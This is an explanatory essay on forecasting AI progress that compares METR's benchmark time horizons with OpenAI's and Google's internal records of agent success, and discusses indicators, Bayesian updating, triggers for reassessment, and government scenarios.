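Productivity studies measure people and AI working together, but comparing field results with METR's time horizons requires knowing how often agents finish real tasks by themselves. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses records from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark trends greatly overstate agents' ability to do this. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. By comparison, METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours.

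Naam's main comparison uses newer models, whose METR horizons he estimates from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its internal figure, and six hours for Google, 41 times its internal figure. Part of the gap therefore depends on extrapolation rather than measured horizons.

OpenAI explained its method in September 2026. It analysed sessions in which members of its research organisation, including infrastructure staff and project managers, used coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out uncertain outcomes and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. According to Naam, OpenAI updated the method in November, and Google published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but the chart covered only one period, which is not enough to calculate a growth rate.

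| | METR's time horizons | OpenAI's internal records |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Fixed test suite | Whatever staff give to agents |
| Human time | Timed attempts, with estimates for many long tasks | Estimates |
| Judge of success | Scoring software | AI classifier |
| Human help | None | Staff can intervene |

In November, OpenAI reported that agents' success rate had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 72% in answering technical questions, 29% in building environments to train and test models, and 25% in writing code for inference systems, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). An overall average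 therefore depends heavily on which tasks staff delegate.

### Why the field figures are lower

Some of the gap may come from different measures of human time. In METR's earlier comparison, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix the same problems. If METR's times reflect people new to the code and OpenAI's estimates reflect experienced staff, correcting for that difference alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to between 1.8-fold and 6.6-fold. OpenAI describes its measure only as the estimated time a human would take, so nobody outside the company can make this correction with confidence.

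Impossible tasks also shorten the measured horizon. A task can be impossible because the researcher's instructions are ambiguous or the agent's tools fail. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent needs to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a slope of β = 0.6, as in the earlier hypothetical example, the measured 80% horizon would be a fifth of its true length, and the measured 50% horizon would be about two-thirds of its true length. Naam raised his OpenAI estimate to allow for this problem, but the right adjustment is uncertain and has a large effect on the 80% horizon.

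Staff may also change what they delegate as agents improve. In an invented example, agents' success rate rises from 40% to 60% on routine tasks and from 10% to 30% on messy ones. If messy tasks grow from 20% to 60% of delegated work over the same period, the overall success rate rises only from 34% to 42%, even though agents have gained 20 points on both kinds of task. The overall rate can also rise by more than agents have improved, if staff learn which tasks suit agents and stop delegating the others. OpenAI warns that part of its reported improvement may come from such changes in delegation.

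The role of human help is harder to assess. OpenAI reported in September that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Counting these as full successes would exaggerate what agents can do alone. But researchers who expect to intervene may begin with a brief, vague instruction, and an agent that fails with that instruction might have succeeded with a complete one. METR's test tasks do not have this problem because their instructions must be complete from the start.

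Agents can be useful even if their success rate is low. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports a small poll in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the company's newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. In a separate survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. That answer implies that agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive, but METR's first trial is a reason not to take such answers literally.

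### Differences in level and in growth

Naam's strongest claim is that the gap is widening. If horizons double every four months, a constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by five doublings, or about 20 months. A widening gap would keep adding to that delay.

OpenAI's two groups of tasks are enough to roughly estimate the growth rate. The calculation uses the midpoint of each group's time range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draws METR's success curve through the two groups' success rates.

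| Horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% time horizon, the task length at which systems succeed half the time, grew nearly as fast as in recent benchmark trends, but the 80% horizon hardly grew. This is because success on the longer tasks improved so much that the curve of success rate against task length became flatter.

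The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data, though, because both groups contain only tasks of at least two hours and the curve has to extend down to about a quarter of an hour. If agents had succeeded on 33% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes and its doubling time less than eight months. Success rates on short tasks would give a much more reliable 80% horizon. Naam's figure of 16 minutes matches the estimated 80% horizon but only weakly confirms it, because he had adjusted his figure upwards.

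The index scores provide a benchmark for the same company. iXBT reports that OpenAI has gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index since August 2025. Naam notes that a gain of about five points has corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Seven months of progress at that rate would multiply the horizon by 3.8, compared with 2.6 at 50% success and 1.3 at 80% in the internal records. The records therefore support Naam on the direction of the difference, but its size is very uncertain.

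### Forecasters' replies and messier tests

Forecasters who use benchmarks had partly anticipated this objection. Naam acknowledges that *AI 2027* said real tasks might be much harder than METR's. He also concedes that even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings.

A critic quoted in Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* puts more weight on the agreement between benchmarks, arguing that METR's time horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index and RE-Bench all show rapid exponential growth and that extending these trends implies very short timelines. This agreement does not answer Naam, because all three rely heavily on tasks with checkable results. A better reply is METR's evidence that Anthropic's index had sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, although outsiders cannot judge how strong that evidence is.

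METR's November 2026 evaluations offer another test of the claim, because METR gave successive models the same kind of open-ended work. When the task was to design a new AI evaluation, METR's staff rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", Newsroom America reports. So models are improving at work that requires judgement, although the staff considered none of the designs useful. The ratings are too coarse to show whether this improvement is as fast as on coding tasks. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

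### Forecasting when the two series diverge

The choice between a benchmark series and a field series depends first on what is being forecast. METR's horizons are the better starting point for predicting performance on well-specified software problems. Records of delegated tasks are more relevant for predicting how much research an AI can do inside a company, and releases and usage are more relevant than either for predicting effects on customers. Rapid growth in commits would be a poor basis for forecasting usage, given what Demirer and colleagues found.

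A forecaster then has to decide whether the gap between the series is constant. The table extends the rough OpenAI estimates to tasks of 167 hours (a working month), starting in October 2026.

| Horizon in October 2026 | Assumed doubling time | Wait until it reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|
| 133 minutes at 50% success | 5 months | 2.6 years |
| 16 minutes at 80% success | 5 months | 3.9 years |
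| 24 minutes at 80% success | 7.6 months | 5.5 years |
| 16 minutes at 80% success | 19 months | 14 years |

The third row shows the effect of changing one success rate by two percentage points. With data this sensitive, choosing the fastest or the slowest row would give a false impression of precision. A forecaster can give each growth rate a probability, use each rate to predict the next set of internal results, and then raise the probabilities of the rates that predict well. At 80% success, a five-month doubling time implies a horizon of about 37 minutes in April 2027, while a 19-month doubling time implies about 20 minutes.

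Companies could make this comparison much more informative by keeping a random sample of delegated tasks, removing confidential details where necessary, and running every new model on the same sample. Because the tasks would stay the same, changes in what people delegate could not cause a rise in success. Staff who do not know which model produced the work could grade some of the results to check the AI classifier. Companies would still need to add a new sample each year, because the old one would gradually become less representative of their work.

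## Indicators to watch and triggers for reassessment

Forecasters who plan to update on new results need to decide beforehand which results would change their minds. An indicator is an observable quantity or event that should affect a forecast. A trigger is an indicator value at which people have agreed in advance to reconsider a forecast or plan. The 2020 research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* suggested collecting data on all proposed indicators in one repository, including social indicators as well as benchmarks and compute.

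### AISI's list of limitations

In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Understanding AI Trajectories*, which identifies eight limitations that still prevented AI from automating most cognitive labour. For each limitation, it lists indicators of progress. Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues drew on a literature review, interviews with experts inside and outside the institute, and a workshop with its research staff. AISI's short summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, describes six areas of weakness.

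| Area of weakness | Evidence that would show progress |
|---|---|
| Tasks whose results are hard to verify | Wins in competitions that software cannot grade, such as essay prizes |
| Tasks that take people a long time | Longer time horizons, in software and in other fields |
| Complex environments | Better results in field tests, such as running a vending machine at a profit |
| Reliability | Higher scores on long chains of reasoning, and fewer invented facts |
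| Adaptability | Better use of long documents and conversations, and practical methods for models to keep learning after release |
| Original insight | More AI-generated hypotheses that survive testing, and AI-written papers in leading journals |

Some of these weaknesses affect each other. For example, poor reliability limits performance on long tasks, because a system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time.

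AISI mostly interviewed experts who think continued scaling of language models will be enough to produce AGI, because it wanted to study barriers that might be overcome fairly soon. The experts' agreement is therefore no evidence that scaling will suffice. Experts who doubt it might have proposed other indicators, such as tests of causal reasoning.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports which milestones researchers said would considerably change their views. The topic came up in 22 interviews. Coding ability was the most common answer, with eight mentions, and productivity gains had three. Two participants would watch for companies keeping their best models for internal use to gain a research advantage.

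One participant's milestone was a tenfold increase in AI researchers' productivity. In a later poll, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated a twelvefold gain, but METR considered the poll very weak evidence. Without an agreed way to measure productivity, people can disagree about whether the milestone has already been reached.

### AISI's indicators in 2026

Progress on long tasks has been much faster than the seven-month doubling time used in AISI's summary, which implied that models would complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate by 2030. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites METR time horizons of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. That is 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one about every three months. At the seven-month rate, the horizon would have grown to only about 40 minutes. METR's doubling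 times from January 2026 imply that models will reach month-long tasks between March 2027 and March 2028, roughly two to three years before AISI's date.

Reliability has improved but remains a weakness. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate, but only about three hours at 80%.

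The evidence on original insight comes mostly from mathematics. By August, Ajeya Cotra judged that AI had arguably produced research good enough for a top mathematics journal. This is close to the evidence AISI asked for. But mathematicians can check a proof without running an experiment, so this result is weaker evidence about other sciences.

On hard-to-verify tasks, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful in November, although newer models came closer than older ones. A forecaster who watched only the long-task indicator would have missed how uneven progress was.

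### What makes an indicator informative

An indicator is informative if a forecaster expects to see it much more often under one view of the future than under another. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

P(fast if seen) = P(seen if fast) × P(fast) / P(seen)

Suppose a forecaster gives fast progress a 30% chance and slow progress 70%. They think an indicator has an 80% chance of appearing by the end of next year if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. The overall chance of seeing it is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. The probability of fast progress rises to 0.24/0.38, or 63%, if the indicator appears by then and falls to 0.06/0.62, or about 10%, if it does not.

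| Chance of the sign under fast progress | Chance under slow progress | Probability of fast progress if it appears | Probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |
| 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |

The forecaster learns nothing from the sign in the second row, because it is equally likely under both views. The third row resembles many benchmark records. Almost everyone expects another record next year, so only its absence would be much of a surprise. The last row shows a rare event that would be strong evidence if it happened, but its absence would mean little.

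As with conditional forecasts about a crux, the forecaster has to write down these chances before the result is known.

Several indicators are more informative than one only if they provide separate evidence. Suppose each of two signs appears 80% of the time when a hypothesis is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Seeing both raises the hypothesis's probability from 30% to 87% if the signs are independent, but only to 63% if the second always appears with the first. AISI's indicators partly overlap. AISI recommends METR's time horizons for tracking long tasks and the HCAST and RE-Bench collections for tracking reliability, but those collections supplied 104 of the 170 tasks in METR's original suite.

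### RAND's ratings and cruxes

In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues rated six signals commonly cited in debates about AGI dates. They rated how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | High | Compute is necessary for capability but not sufficient |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
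| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Definitions vary and the groups of forecasters are biased |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | They may fail if methods change |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | Nobody has a track record |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Experts in different fields do not agree |

A robust signal can still be uninformative. Compute has grown steadily for years, and many people who doubt that current methods can reach AGI expect it to keep growing, so another year of growth should do little to settle their dispute with those who expect scaling to succeed. The high rating for forecasts moving earlier is also debatable because, according to the review itself, forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

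The review also identifies three cruxes in the debate about AGI dates.

| Crux | Question | What would help resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Will scaling current methods be enough for AGI? | Whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar problems, causal reasoning and long tasks |
| Diffusion | How quickly would AGI change the economy? | Possibly only seeing how much more capable systems cope with barriers to adoption |
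| Takeoff | How fast will capabilities grow once AI matches people at key cognitive tasks? | The share of AI research that AI does |

Indicators for the capability crux can become outdated quickly. The review describes models as performing far below experts on two difficult tests, ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath. Yet an earlier chapter reports that one model scored roughly 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. People who expect scaling to succeed can count these results in their favour, while sceptics can reply that the models have become good at particular kinds of puzzle. Neither side had said in advance how likely it thought such scores were, so the results do less to settle the dispute than they could have.

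Evidence about diffusion is ambiguous because it roughly fits both the view that change will be rapid and the view that it will be slow. ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months, but a study of the Danish labour market found little effect through early 2024. People on either side can cite the history of electricity, which also took decades to raise productivity measurably.

Judging whether takeoff is approaching requires tracking both the share of research that AI does and how fast capabilities are improving. If advances are becoming harder to find, companies may need more automation just to maintain their pace, so a rising share is stronger evidence of a coming acceleration when capabilities are also improving faster. METR examined both at Anthropic for this reason.

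### Independent checks on forecasting models

Sarma and colleagues want outside teams to test influential forecasting models as rigorously as scientists test climate models. One candidate is Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model, which estimates when developers could afford enough compute for transformative AI, partly by comparison with the human brain. Modest changes to its assumptions about the brain can shift the date by decades. The proposed checks include repeating the calculations, finding which assumptions matter most, building competing models, and asking critics to construct cases in which the forecasts fail. The review also recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

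The review itself relied on language models to draft most of its text. In the drafts, the researchers found references to nonexistent papers, outdated facts, and claims stated more confidently than in their sources. They verified every citation before publication and noticed no consistent bias, but they acknowledge that the models could share blind spots. The researchers did not search the broad literature systematically, so their ratings are best read as a considered judgement about it.

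### Choosing a trigger

According to the review, planners should reconsider a long timeline if, for example, AI completes several-week software projects by itself or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

Whether the second trigger has been met depends on what "substantially automated" means. At Anthropic in August 2026, AI led 26% of research and development work and led or collaborated on more than 90%. The company was about halfway to the trigger if AI must lead the work, but had passed it long before if close collaboration counts. A usable version would specify the scale, the level on that scale, the companies it covers and who decides whether they have crossed it.

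Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that automatically set off a particular response. AI has passed professional examinations and saturated difficult benchmarks, but no single result has dramatically changed policy. People also disagree about what a milestone means once it is reached, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. A trigger can avoid much of this problem by requiring a prompt review without fixing the response in advance.

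Different decisions also need different triggers. The review recommends basing security measures on demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before it goes on sale. Support for workers can depend on observed job losses and wages, if governments have built the programmes in advance.

The right level for a trigger depends on how long the response takes and how often someone checks the indicator. Suppose a government wants a year to prepare before models can complete tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours). If time horizons double every four months, they will grow eightfold during that year, so preparation must start when they reach about 21 hours. The trigger should be lower if checks are infrequent, because the horizon could pass it just after one check and nobody would notice until the next.

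| How often someone checks | Trigger if horizons double every 4 months | Trigger if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously | 21 hours | 51 hours |
| Every three months | 12 hours | 38 hours |
| Once a year | 2.6 hours | 16 hours |

If METR's 50% time horizon doubles every four months and is checked quarterly, preparation should have begun in February 2026, when the horizon reached 12 hours. With annual checks, preparation should have begun at a shorter horizon, which models passed in 2025.

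Sarma and colleagues call for monitoring that uses many imperfect indicators and updates rapidly, more like quantitative finance than an annual assessment. They note that the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 needed two updates before the end of that year.

Faster monitoring also produces more false alarms. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, so it could have crossed a trigger through measurement error alone. Waiting for a second model to confirm the result would reduce this risk but could take several months. A response that takes little effort, such as a new forecast, can follow the first crossing, while more demanding responses can wait for confirmation.

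### Scenarios without probabilities

Governments often plan for several possible futures, called scenarios, instead of relying on a single forecast. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four scenarios developed for the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries. AI progress stalls in one scenario, and slows, continues or accelerates in the others. The scenarios draw on a literature review, expert interviews, trend extrapolation and foresight methods such as mapping the drivers of change. The paper describes each scenario partly by scoring AI from 1 to 5 on abilities such as language, creativity and physical manipulation.

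The UK's Government Office for Science based its first AI scenarios, in 2023, on five uncertainties, including capability, safety and geopolitics. It defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The office removed those that were implausible or incoherent, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition also has five scenarios but treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty, because AI use can spread without replacing workers to the same extent.

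The OECD and UK scenarios differ at the low end. In the OECD's first scenario, capabilities stay at roughly their late-2025 level, while even the lowest capability score in the UK scenarios corresponds to systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. A planner who used only the UK scenarios would therefore never test a policy against a plateau in capabilities.

Neither set includes probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues considered the future too uncertain to assign them, and the Government Office for Science left them outside its scope. Scenarios without probabilities can help a department test whether a policy would work in several futures, but nobody can score them as forecasts, and they don't help the department decide how much to spend on preparing for each one.

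Planners can assign their own probabilities to the OECD's four scenarios and update them with indicators. The table starts with equal probabilities and uses invented figures for how likely each of two indicators is under each scenario. The first indicator is that, by the end of 2027, models complete week-long software tasks 80% of the time. The second is that models in ordinary use keep learning from experience. The calculation assumes that the indicators are independent within each scenario.

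| Scenario | Starting probability | Chance of week-long tasks | Probability after that sign | Chance of continual learning | Probability after both signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 25% | 2% | 1% | 2% | Under 1% |
| Progress slows | 25% | 20% | 11% | 5% | 2% |
| Progress continues | 25% | 70% | 37% | 10% | 11% |
| Progress accelerates | 25% | 95% | 51% | 60% | 88% |

The first sign nearly rules out a stall but does little to distinguish between the two fastest scenarios. Continual learning is a much better way to tell them apart, because AI still lacks much of this ability in the OECD's scenario where progress merely continues.

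Capability indicators are less useful for distinguishing the UK scenarios. In the two slow scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows only after 2028, so rapid gains in 2026 and 2027 are compatible with all five scenarios. Early evidence of a slowdown would have to come from its causes, such as shortages of compute or of data for specialised work. Benchmark scores for the leading models would also not show which slow scenario was happening, because both have the same capability score. The two scenarios differ mainly in how close freely available models come to the best closed ones and how well defences limit misuse.

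### Indicators that become targets

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. A developer that trains specifically for a test can raise its score without improving the underlying ability as much. If such training raised the chance of seeing the sign under slow progress from 20% to 60% in the earlier Bayes example, seeing the sign would raise the probability of fast progress from 30% to only 36%, instead of 63%.

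Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with new questions every month, tasks that software generates at the time of the test, and private question sets with strict access controls. They also recommend combining tests that lose their value at different rates. Field results are harder to game, although a company can still choose which ones to publish.

If crossing a trigger would bring new restrictions, a company has a reason to stay just below it or to interpret its definition narrowly. Measures of research automation are especially easy to distort in this way because companies both collect the data and classify the work. An outside evaluator with access to the records could check the classification.

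### Forecasts and pauses that change the outcome

Forecasts can also affect the events they describe. The US semiconductor industry, for example, used Gordon Moore's prediction about computer chips as the baseline for its planning documents, which helped companies coordinate their investment. A forecast of rapid AI progress can attract money and talent that speed up development, while a forecast of slow progress may reduce investment or make people complacent about risks.

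Publishing a warning can also make the predicted outcome less likely. Suppose a forecaster gives a dangerous capability a 60% chance of arriving by 2028 if development continues normally and a 10% chance if governments impose a pause. With a 10% chance of a pause, the overall probability is 55%. If publishing the forecast raises the chance of a pause to 30%, the overall probability falls to 45%. The 55% forecast was reasonable before publication but is now too high, although the technology has not changed.

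Publishing the two conditional forecasts separately avoids this problem, as long as publication affects only the chance of a pause. It is also more useful to policymakers. As Sarma and colleagues point out, they can infer little from a 20% chance of an event about whether a particular decision would change that chance. Similarly, the UK scenarios leave out new action by the UK government so that departments can test different policies against the same background.

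A pause also changes what a forecaster should infer from an indicator. In the Bayes example, the absence of a sign lowered the probability of fast progress from 30% to 10%. But if a pause made the sign impossible whether the underlying pace was fast or slow, its absence would not be evidence of either, and the probability should stay at 30%. A forecaster who ignored the pause would conclude that the technology had reached its limits, and would predict poorly what happens when development resumes.
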